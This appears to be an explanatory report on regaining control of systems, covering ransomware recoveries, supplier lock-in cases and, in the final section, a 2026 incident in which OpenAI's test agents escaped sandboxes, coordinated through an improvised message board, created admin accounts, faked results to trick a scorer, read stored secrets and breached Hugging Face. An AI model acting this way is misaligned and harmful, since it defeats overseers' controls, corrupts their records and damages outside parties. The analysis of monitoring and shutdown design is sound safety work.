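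Most of the delay came from problems that the decryption key could not solve. The HSE had no complete list of its applications, so staff had to find out what each one did, who was responsible for it and which servers it needed. They also had no agreed order of priority and no offline copies of the network diagrams. A few people held much of the knowledge, and everyone else had to wait for them. E-mail was especially hard to repair. Some mailboxes were empty even after the service returned, and by September staff had made more than 38,000 requests for help with e-mail.

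The directory was an exception. The HSE recovered its main directory within days, and the directory was the only system for which it had a written IT recovery plan for an event of this size. For the other systems, staff had to invent the procedures as they went. This suggests that the plan helped, although one case cannot prove it.

The HSE also had to check that each machine was safe. Ten days after the attack, the HSE and its security firm issued rules that every system had to meet before rejoining the network. Even so, staff reconnected at least one possibly infected machine before anyone had cleared it. Central control also had drawbacks. The HSE told hospitals to switch off and wait for instructions, but one hospital hired a firm to check its systems and resumed radiotherapy within the first week.

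Without the key, recovery would probably have been much slower. The HSE had begun restoring from backups, but the ransomware had encrypted some of the online ones, and staff had copied data to offline tapes only from time to time. PwC thought it highly likely that some data would have been lost for good.

### Change Healthcare's ransom

Change Healthcare handles about 15 billion transactions a year, passing claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. The insurance and health company UnitedHealth bought it in 2022. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that criminals had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal on 12 February 2024. The portal required only a password. The intruders copied data between 17 and 20 February and started the ransomware on the 21st. UnitedHealth then cut its connections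 to Change's data centers, and Witty said nothing had spread to the parent company.

UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, its written answers to senators, confirm that the intruders reached the directory server and that the company paid $22 million in bitcoin. Witty said the decision to pay was his and that his overriding priority had been protecting people's personal information.

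If the payment was meant to keep the data private, UnitedHealth received only a promise in return. In April 2024 a second criminal group, RansomHub, reportedly held the data and was demanding more money. Someone posted 22 screenshots, apparently of stolen files, on the dark web, where they stayed for about a week. Some showed health information. UnitedHealth said it knew of no further publication, but it could not confirm that every copy was gone. It still had to identify the people whose data was stolen and offer them protection against identity theft. By July 2025 the number of people affected had reached 192.7 million, nearly two-thirds of the American population, according to Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025).

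UnitedHealth still needed a clean rebuild after paying the ransom. Change had duplicate servers in separate data centers to keep services running if one server or site failed, but like Maersk's domain controllers, they could not be relied on in an attack that reached many systems at once. UnitedHealth restored services from backups made before the attack, on a new and separate network. It issued about 11,000 clean devices to staff and contractors. Before each service returned, engineers replaced its passwords and encryption keys, scanned it with tools from at least two outside firms, and tested its security.

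How long recovery took depends on what one counts. Witty testified that 99 percent of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again by 7 March, about two weeks after the attack. On 1 May he said medical claims nationwide were near normal, but that was partly because doctors and hospitals had switched to other companies. Change's own payment processing was at 86 percent of its earlier level. Change did not restore its clearinghouse, which checks claims and passes them to insurers, until November, nine months after the attack. TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack* (2024) listed pharmacy claims management among the functions still not fully restored, and KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024) reported that work on other platforms continued.

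The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion in 2024, almost twice its first estimate of $1.6 billion (Healthcare Dive, 2025), and the ransom was less than 1 percent of the $3.1 billion.

### Customers with no other route

Doctors and hospitals could keep treating patients while Change was down, but many could not get paid. In a March 2024 American Hospital Association survey, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial damage, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 year later*. Nearly three-quarters reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. The association represents hospitals and was pressing for relief, but senators described similar problems. A Texas health center was at one point waiting for payment on $14 million in claims, and another stopped offering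 dental care to save money. A mental health practice in Rhode Island went more than two months without payment from UnitedHealth's own subsidiary, and its owner missed mortgage payments.

UnitedHealth sent some customers to its competitors and made interest-free loans to others. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse* puts the loans at $8.5 billion, of which borrowers had repaid $3.2 billion by November 2024. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, advanced about $3.3 billion more, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. Like a manual fallback, the loans gave doctors and hospitals more time before the lack of payments forced them to close. They were less useful to small practices that could not wait. A senator said that several in Louisiana were turned down at first and received money only after appealing.

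Customers also took time to recover after the service came back. In the hospital association's account, 60 percent of hospitals needed between two weeks and three months to return to normal after Change had restored its systems. They had claims to resubmit and payments to match. AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024), updated in June 2026, reports that doctors' practices are still dealing with financial and legal effects. UnitedHealth now advises its customers to have at least two ways to send claims. A practice can set up a second one in advance at a modest cost, but doing so is hard during an outage, when thousands of others are also trying to switch.

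Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers were in a similar position in 2025. The British carmaker shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August and did not begin to restart production until early October. The suppliers could not easily sell parts made for its cars to anyone else. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company to help it support its suppliers.

### What a key restores

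A working decryption key makes encrypted files readable again, which can matter a great deal when backups are missing or out of date, as they partly were in Ireland. But the key does not remove the intruder, close the original way in or show which accounts are safe. It also does not affect data the criminals have already copied.

| Organization | Payment | Main means of recovery | Time to recover |
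|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | None, since no key existed | Reinstallation, with one surviving copy of the directory | 10 days to 5 weeks |
| HSE | None | Free key, plus some backups | About 4 months |
| Change Healthcare | $22 million | Older backups in a new environment | 2 months for most systems, 9 for the clearinghouse |

In the two slower recoveries in the table, the attackers had a key to offer, but this doesn't show that keys slow recovery, because the three organizations also differed in size, preparation and what they counted as recovered. A survey that simply compared victims who paid with victims who used backups would have a similar flaw, because organizations with good backups have less reason to pay. A fair test would compare victims who paid with victims who didn't, among those whose backups were equally damaged.

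A company can still have a financial reason to pay. Let R be the ransom, p the chance that the key works, D the number of days it would save, and h the harm per day. On money alone, paying is worth it when

p × D × h > R

For NotPetya, p was zero, so no ransom was worth paying. The attack on Change cost $3.1 billion, or about $10 million a day over the 314 days from the attack to the end of 2024. A key certain to work would have been worth $22 million if it saved a little over two days. One with a 10 percent chance of working would have needed to save 22 days. These figures overstate the case for paying, because a faster recovery would not have avoided all of the cost, such as the part caused by the stolen data. The formula also leaves out the harm to others, since every ransom helps finance attacks on new victims.

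An organization can lower D, the days a key would save, by preparing and rehearsing its rebuild before any attack, which makes a key worth less to it. PwC recommends offline backups of every critical system (including the directory), a restore procedure that staff have tested, and a list of applications in order of priority. Colonial Pipeline might not have paid its ransom if it had recently tested its backups. A prepared organization would still have to deal with stolen data, and paying a ransom would not prove that the criminals had deleted it.

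## Taking a system back from a supplier

An organization can also lose control of a system by paying another company to run it for so long that nobody else knows how. In 2021 Britain's state-owned Post Office was preparing to leave Fujitsu, the Japanese company behind its Horizon branch system, but it has since extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2027. The British bank TSB left its supplier over one weekend in April 2018, and up to 1.9 million customers could not get into their accounts. In 2026 the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

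### What the customer no longer has

When a company outsources a system, its own specialists usually move to the supplier, retire or find other work. After some years, nobody at the company can tell whether the supplier's price is fair or its explanation of a fault is correct. The company may also lack the source code, which programmers need to change the software, and technical data such as drawings, repair manuals and descriptions of how the system connects to others.

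A copy of the code is of little use without the legal right to change it or show it to a competing supplier. Some customers pay a third party to hold the code in escrow and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt, but escrow helps only if someone can still build a working system from the code. To test a replacement, the customer also needs a test system with realistic data and connections to the banks or government databases the current system uses. The supplier may own the only suitable one.

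Post Office signed its contract with Fujitsu in July 1999. Almost 22 years later, its procurement notice *IT services* (2021) announced that the contract would now include a process for accessing specified Fujitsu intellectual property, to help Post Office modernize the system and leave Fujitsu. The notice also gave the "risk of incomplete transfer of know-how" as a reason for staying with Fujitsu in the meantime.

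### The price and time of leaving

Lock-in is the cost and time of leaving a supplier. Let a be what the customer pays each year now, b what it would pay a new supplier, and N the number of years it would use the new one. Let E be the one-off cost of leaving, which includes moving the data, retraining staff and paying both suppliers while they overlap. On money alone, leaving is worth it when

N × (a − b) > E

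Suppose a new supplier would charge £30 million a year, the two contracts would overlap for two years, and the other costs of moving would be £40 million. Then E is 2 × 30 + 40 = £100 million. If the customer expects to use the new system for ten years, moving saves money only if the present supplier charges over £10 million a year more than the new supplier. If the new system would last only five years, the difference must be over £20 million a year.

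A customer leaving a supplier can be limited more by time than by money, because it has to start early enough for the replacement to work before the old contract ends. When Post Office recognized serious delays to its replacement for Horizon in October 2023, its contract with Fujitsu had 17 months left. Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) explains that no alternative could have been ready in that time. Post Office therefore had to extend the contract, whatever Fujitsu charged.

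### Horizon and the people it accused

Horizon keeps the accounts of more than 11,500 Post Office branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. According to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*, prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 subpostmasters. The Post Office brought many of these cases, relying on figures from a system it could not fully examine without Fujitsu.

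That dependence explains only part of the scandal. A Post Office director admitted in 2018 that the company had known of errors in Horizon but had not told its branches, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued?* As with Robodebt, some of the people who were warned did not act. Compensation is still under way. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reported in October that 87 percent of claims had been settled.

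### The replacement that Post Office tried to build

Post Office first tried to stop using Fujitsu's data centers. In 2021 it planned to move Horizon to a cloud provider by March 2023, with Fujitsu continuing to support the software. The move met "fundamental technical challenges", and Post Office went back to Fujitsu's data centers, according to Post Office's *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023). Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, in one large program written in outdated versions of its programming languages. Engineers therefore cannot easily move or change one part by itself.

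The company was also developing a complete replacement, New Branch IT (NBIT), largely in-house. Computer Weekly reported that the project's budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion and its schedule slipped by up to five years. In 2024 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority (IPA), which reviewed large government projects, rated NBIT "currently unachievable".

Post Office's head of transformation, Chris Brocklesby, told its board that the IPA's reviewers "were not system building experts" and attributed the rating to the company's profile and the program's complexity. But Public Digital, a consulting firm that interviewed 47 Post Office employees, found much the same problems:

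- Too few senior people had experience of a project this large. Post Office planned to increase the team from 327 people to 526 by March 2025, which the consultants called unachievable because such specialists were scarce and the salaries uncompetitive.
- Programmers had tested little of the early code, and defects remained widespread.
- The team had developed and tested the system mainly with branches that Post Office ran directly, although subpostmasters ran most of the network.
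- Post Office was writing its own sales-counter software, which it could have bought.

Post Office had also bought branch equipment, which sat in a warehouse because the software was not ready. Building the software in-house would have freed the company from Fujitsu, but it required the kind of staff that a company loses when it outsources. A smaller project, such as replacing one of Horizon's five functions, would have shown earlier whether Post Office could hire and manage such staff.

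The £1.1 billion budget was hard to justify as a saving, because it would pay for about 27 years of Fujitsu's support at the latest price of £41 million a year. The two figures do not cover the same work, but the case for leaving clearly rested on Horizon's age and subpostmasters' distrust of it. According to Post Office's *Freedom of Information Request* (2025), board members agreed on a new approach in November 2024, and the company and the government made the final decision on 21 January 2025.

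### One more year with Fujitsu

Meanwhile, the Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's contract. The most recent extension appears in the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, published in November 2025.

| Notice published | What Post Office extended | Reason | New end date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Support for Horizon | To prepare for leaving | March 2024, with an optional extra year | £42.5 million |
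| April 2023 | Data centers and central network | The move to the cloud had failed | March 2024 | £16.5 million |
| March 2025 | Horizon services | NBIT was late | March 2026 | £63 million |
| November 2025 | Horizon services | No new operator was ready | March 2027 | £41 million |

British procurement rules allow such an extension without a new competition if changing supplier is impractical and the increase is less than half of the original contract's value. Post Office calculated that the £41 million was 4.8 percent of the original £847 million. According to the same notice, the contract's total value had by then reached £2,479 million, almost three times the original. A rule that examines each extension separately can let a customer use repeated one-year extensions to stay with one supplier indefinitely.

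Fujitsu was not eager to stay either. In 2024 it said it would continue only if Post Office convinced it that there was a viable plan to replace Horizon, Computer Weekly reported. Lock-in is especially dangerous when the supplier is reluctant to stay, because the customer may have to keep it working for years.

### Horizon's position in late 2026

Post Office now plans to change Horizon's operator first and replace the system later. The consulting company Accenture signed a contract in June 2026 to take over running Horizon. Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* describes a transfer of "knowledge, ways of working and key people" from Fujitsu. Accenture will also develop the new system's back end, and OneView Commerce will supply the sales-counter software.

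The plan has already been delayed. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported a further delay to the sales-counter contract at the end of June. Post Office had signed it by August, when its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* said detailed timelines were still to come. Post Office's *Group Strategic Plan 2030* (2026) promises the replacement by 2030. The November 2025 notice allows for Fujitsu to continue for another 6 to 12 months after March 2027, and the BBC's sources thought its contract could run until 2028.

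Changing the operator first should end the dependence on Fujitsu sooner, and Accenture will learn how Horizon works before having to replace it. But this requires two risky changes, and in 2021 Post Office argued against switching suppliers twice within two or three years. The new arrangement may not be cheaper. Post Office estimated the operator's contract at £269 million over five years, or about £54 million a year, though that includes stabilizing Horizon and, if required, moving it to the cloud.

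Post Office could also become dependent on Accenture. In 2026 it gave Accenture another contract without competition, for cloud services that connect to Horizon and many other systems. Its justification was close to the reasoning that kept Fujitsu in place. It said that "only Accenture could do this work" and keep the services running while preparing them for another supplier.

### TSB's single weekend

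After Lloyds Banking Group split TSB off in 2013, TSB kept paying to use the computer systems of Lloyds, which was now a competitor. The European Union had required Lloyds to sell branches in return for its government rescue. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, and Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, adapted the Sabadell banking platform for Britain. SABIS was also to run it for TSB, so TSB was moving from one supplier to another.

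TSB had planned to move in November 2017 but postponed because the platform was not ready. It moved almost all of its 5.2 million customers over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform failed as soon as people began to use it. Many customers could not log in, some saw other people's accounts, and branches and telephone lines also had problems. TSB did not return to normal until December.

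The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for TSB's board and published its report in November 2019. It concluded that the platform was not ready and that SABIS was not ready to operate it. It criticized three decisions in particular.

TSB had chosen to move nearly all its customers at once, and its directors had not asked enough about the risks. A single move avoids the expense and complexity of running two platforms side by side. But if TSB had moved 5 percent of its customers first, the same failure would have affected about 260,000 people, and the rest would have stayed on a system that worked.

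After the postponement, TSB set a new target date before it had worked out how long the remaining tasks would take. Teams then ran tests in parallel instead of in sequence as planned, which left less time to fix the problems they found.

The new platform ran from two data centers, but SABIS had tested only one under heavy load. Faults in the other, or in the way the two shared the work, could therefore go unnoticed until customers started using the platform.

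TSB disputed parts of the report. It said that the main cause was the failure to test both data centers, and that nobody had told the board about this. It also said that its directors had questioned executives in detail and taken expert advice. This is a fair defense of the directors' honesty, and the question someone should have asked is easier to see in hindsight. But it is a weaker defense of the process, because the board was relying on the supplier's assurances about its own work. A request for the results from each data center would have exposed the gap.

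The regulators reached a similar view, and in December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, partly for failing to manage the risks of outsourcing. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, and TSB had not properly checked whether they were ready. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. TSB had paid £32.7 million in redress to customers, and it put the total cost of the failure in 2018 at about £330 million, much more than the fines.

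### Repairing the F-35

The American military owns its F-35 fighters but cannot fully maintain them on its own. Lockheed Martin designed the F-35 and manages most of its maintenance. The Pentagon did not obtain all the technical data it would need to do the work itself or hire someone else.

Under American defense contracts, the government's rights to technical data depend largely on who paid for the development. The government can generally use and share data from work it funded entirely. If a contractor developed a part at its own expense, the government may have the drawings but usually cannot give them to a competitor to manufacture the part. Wider rights are cheapest before the government has chosen a design, while companies are still competing, because afterwards only one company can sell them.

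The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described the consequences in *F-35 Aircraft* (2023). Only about 55 percent of the aircraft could perform a mission in March 2023, far below the military's goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair because the military was years behind setting up its own repair depots. Mechanics told the auditors they lacked the technical data for some repairs and had to wait for contractors. A shortage of spare parts and inadequate training also kept aircraft on the ground, so better data alone would not have solved the problem.

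In 2023, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called the original failure to secure the data "acquisition malpractice". Contractors reply that they invested in these designs and that the government has to pay for the rights. The government could reasonably decide not to buy the rights for every part. But it would then have to identify the parts its own mechanics must be able to repair, for example when contractors cannot reach a base during a war, and buy at least the data for those.

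### Leaving Aspire in stages

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had a similar dependence and got further than Post Office. In 2004 it gave most of its computer systems to a group of suppliers led by the French company Capgemini, with Fujitsu as a major partner. HMRC extended the ten-year contract, called Aspire, to 2017. By March 2014 it had cost £7.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British government spending.

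The tax systems worked well under the Aspire contract, but HMRC was paying too much and had lost the skills to manage a change. In early 2015 a committee of MPs warned that HMRC had made too little progress towards a replacement. HMRC then dropped the idea of replacing everything on one date. It set up its own company to employ technology staff, brought in specialists from the suppliers, and began contracting directly with some companies that had worked under Capgemini. It moved services out of the contract in stages, some as late as 2020.

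This took longer than HMRC had first planned, and HMRC had to coordinate suppliers that Capgemini used to coordinate. Capgemini and Fujitsu kept running some systems under later contracts. But HMRC avoided a failure like TSB's, and at each stage it gained more staff who understood the systems before it attempted the next.

Splitting a large contract does not work without those staff. National Savings & Investments, a state-owned savings bank, planned to replace its supplier Atos with five separate contracts and transfer most services by March 2024. The National Audit Office's *National Savings & Investments’ Business Transformation Programme* (2025) records that government reviewers rated the program "red" two years in a row, meaning success appeared unachievable. The Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I’s transformation programme* (2026) says the bank "did not have the skills to deliver such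 a programme".

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who could set limits on the use of an AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

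An internal Pentagon memo in March, reported by CBS News, told commanders to remove Claude within 180 days. They could request an exemption for essential work if they had no viable alternative to Claude and submitted a plan for reducing the risk. Commanders might therefore keep using a model that the Pentagon considered dangerous enough to ban, because they could not yet do some essential work without it.

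Claude was hard to remove partly because it was built into other companies' products. It had reached classified networks through Palantir, an American data company. Reuters reported that Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, a system that helps the military analyze intelligence and select targets. Contractors replacing a model first have to find every place they use it, including inside tools they bought from someone else. A programmer can quickly redirect a request to a different model, but the new model may answer the same instructions differently. Staff then have to rewrite the instructions, repeat the tests and get security approval for the changed system.

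The courts have not settled the dispute. A federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

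The original six-month period ended in late August, but that is poor evidence of how much of Claude has been removed. Exemptions can extend past that date, and a court ruling can allow the Pentagon to exclude Claude even if no system has been shown to work without it. Progress is better measured by how many systems have passed their tests with another model. Replacing Claude with a competitor under a contract that allows any lawful use would remove Anthropic's restrictions, but the military would still depend just as much on a supplier for updates and repairs.

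### Exit plans on paper

Financial regulators have the most detailed rules on leaving a supplier. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for technology services that support their critical or important functions. Firms must identify alternatives and be able to leave without disrupting their business. Their contracts must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during an adequate transition period. Firms must also test their plans sufficiently and review them periodically.

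In Britain, the PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021) asks banks and insurers to plan for both an orderly exit, in which the supplier cooperates, and a "stressed exit", for instance after the supplier has gone bankrupt. It also asks them to test these plans where possible. The distinction matters because a plan that relies on the supplier's staff to explain the system will fail if those staff have already left.

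The evidence that firms have exit plans is much better than the evidence that the plans work. DORA makes firms keep a register of their technology contracts, which records whether an exit plan exists and how difficult the supplier would be to replace. The register has no entry for the date or result of a test. Earlier guidelines from the European Banking Authority gave an example of testing, which was to analyse the costs, resources and time needed for a transfer. Such an analysis can find missing contract terms, but plans and assurances did not prevent TSB's platform from failing under the load of real customers.

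A firm would learn more by moving one small service, or a few thousand customers, to the alternative and timing the work. It could then compare that time with the transition period in its contract. The test costs money and may inconvenience some customers, so regulators could reasonably require it only for the most important services.

Even a successful test by one firm may be misleading if many firms depend on the same supplier. Change Healthcare's customers found in 2024 that thousands of others were trying to switch at the same time. Suppose 20 banks all plan to move to the same alternative supplier, which has 200 engineers to spare, and each transfer needs 50 of them. Any one bank could test its plan and pass, but if all 20 had to leave together, the supplier would have enough engineers to start only four transfers.

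## How AI systems differ: the OpenAI incident of 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI regained control of an internal service that its AI agents had broken into during tests. It rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By the next day agents had found a way around the repairs, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not stop the tests until 19 July.

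An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Unlike a power grid or an aircraft, an agent can look for a way around a repair, so the incident is a good test of how far the record of earlier failures applies to AI.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products in order to measure the most they could do.

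Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. The main model involved was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release, and it had been trained to be highly persistent. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

The first signs came in May, during training runs. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the sandboxes with software, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team saw examples of both the notes and the internet access.

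On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but the staff may have expected suspicious activity in a test of hacking ability.

### The July cleanup and the breach

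The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. The rebuild also deleted the agents' messages, a side effect according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

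OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. An agent reached the internet by another route just after midnight, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again, also by a new method. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

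About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for information about the program that scored the test, to trick it into accepting a flag they had obtained by cheating. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. None of this was necessary for a good score, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

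Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

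On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. They found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files, and contacted the company about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned from this conversation that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

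| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What it left running |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Nothing that it has reported | Training runs |
| 27 June | Nothing | The ExploitGym run |
| 5–6 July | Artifactory, until the rebuild, and some evaluations | Other research work |
| 7 July | Nothing, and the hacking tests resume | The research model, with the same tasks |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that it has reported | The tests, during the breach |
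| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC | Other work with the research model |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and at first all outside network access from the research sandboxes | Other work with the research model |
| 23 July | All known work with the research model's family | Models derived from it, and one version that staff had missed |
| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and its derivatives | The missed version |
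| 29 July | The missed version | Public products, including GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI regained control late and needed outside help, since Hugging Face ended the breach six days before OpenAI began to stop the tests. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with alarms deliberately, whereas FirstEnergy's alarms in Ohio failed by accident.

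The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's own account, and the company had legal reasons to be careful because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They examined what the agents did but not how OpenAI responded.

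### Why the first cleanup failed

OpenAI's repairs closed the entry points it knew about, and at first they seemed to work. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But the service still had undiscovered flaws, and the agents that returned to it had the same unsolvable tasks as before. Of the tasks agents discussed on the new message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

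Deleting the messages also left the model unchanged. OpenAI reports that it had trained the research model while the first message board and internet route were available. In some training tasks, agents had earned rewards after getting around the intended limits, which made them more likely to do so again. The model was the equivalent of a ransomware victim's infected machine, and OpenAI put it back to work the day after the rebuild.

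The July responders treated the incident as a break-in at one service. To see that the model was the problem, they would have needed to know what the internal team had observed in May and to understand the messages the on-call staff had found in June. OpenAI says their leaders did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. FirstEnergy's operators also had several separate warnings that nobody put together. OpenAI's two accounts, published the same day, differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary says they "should have".

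A small trial before the full restart might have exposed the problem. If 4 percent of agents try to get around their limits, a trial with 200 agents would include about eight such agents, with only a 0.03 percent chance of including none. But someone would have had to monitor the agents, and OpenAI had not connected its best monitoring to these tests.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

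That monitoring uses software to examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The revised procedure has four parts:

1. When the software detects worrying behavior, it notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
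2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour.
3. Staff can end the experiment. If they cannot show within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and others that would let staff halt every test of a given type at once. For severe problems, its eventual aim is a fully automatic shutdown.

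The company also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Under the third part of the new rule, on-call staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. This suits internal tests because a needless pause delays some research but doesn't interrupt customers. A missed alarm disrupted OpenAI's work much more, leading the company to pause some training, keep its largest planned training run on hold and delay its Astra model.

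OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident. OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. Another alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, so the duty to pause probably matters more than the extra day of warning.

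The rule might have stopped agents from reading the stored secrets on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had counted as severe, staff would have had to dismiss it or pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets at 14:43. Staff would still have needed to recognize that the alert was real, and an investigator can wrongly dismiss such an alert as a false alarm when the test itself involves hacking.

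Even this procedure can be too slow, because notification and a decision could together take an hour. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after confidential data first leaked from one of its servers. An automatic shutdown could act within that time, but agents with administrator access might be able to disable it. It therefore has to run on equipment, and with credentials, that the agents cannot reach. An automatic shutdown for a public product would need a higher threshold, because a false alarm could cut off millions of people.

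### An opponent inside the system

The agents' written reasoning gives little sign of the resistance to shutdown that people have worried about in AI systems. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. Some agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results might help other agents. That does not fit well with a strong drive to keep running. No agent alerted a human to what was happening, and the researchers found at most six that considered it.

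The agents still made themselves harder to stop. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions or results that the agents had faked. The agents faked them as small tests of a way to fool the scorer, but investigators use the same records. An agent can obstruct a shutdown without trying to survive, because a control keeps it from getting a passing score.

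A skeptic could object that most of the older failures involved no opponent, so they are weak evidence about a system that changes its approach. The 737 MAX's software had no other way to lower the nose once the pilots had disconnected the trim motor. Knight's engineers made the problem worse, but the router did not adapt to what they did. Lessons from those cases may make people too confident that one correct repair will keep working.

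Ransomware victims did face an opponent, however, and the clean rebuild they needed fits the OpenAI incident much better. OpenAI came closer to a clean rebuild in late July than it had at the start of the month. It cut off the sandboxes, began to rebuild the whole compromised group of machines and took the research model out of use. It had good reason to be thorough, because on 19 July agents running a different internal model had regained administrator access using material they found from earlier agents.

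In one respect OpenAI had an easier task than Ireland's health service or Maersk, because it could switch off its opponent. OpenAI took more than three weeks after the June alert to do so because staff misjudged what they had found. The Ohio blackout and the Robodebt scheme are useful guides to that kind of failure, although neither involved an intruder, while cases with an opponent are more useful for planning the repair.

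### Many copies and little time

An organization can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and any copy it misses during a shutdown can keep running. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If responders try to stop 1,200 agents one by one, with a 99.9 percent chance of success for each, the chance that they miss at least one is about 70 percent. OpenAI similarly missed the version of the research model that staff found six days after reporting that the whole family had been shut down.

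Responders therefore need to stop agents as a group, for example by cutting off the computers that run the model. The mass stop on 12 July suggests that this can work even if some agents keep running. Activity on the message board fell sharply once the main coordinators were gone, and the remaining agents did not rebuild the attack to its earlier scale before Hugging Face shut them out. But some messages survived, and later agents found the board and adopted methods from the first group.

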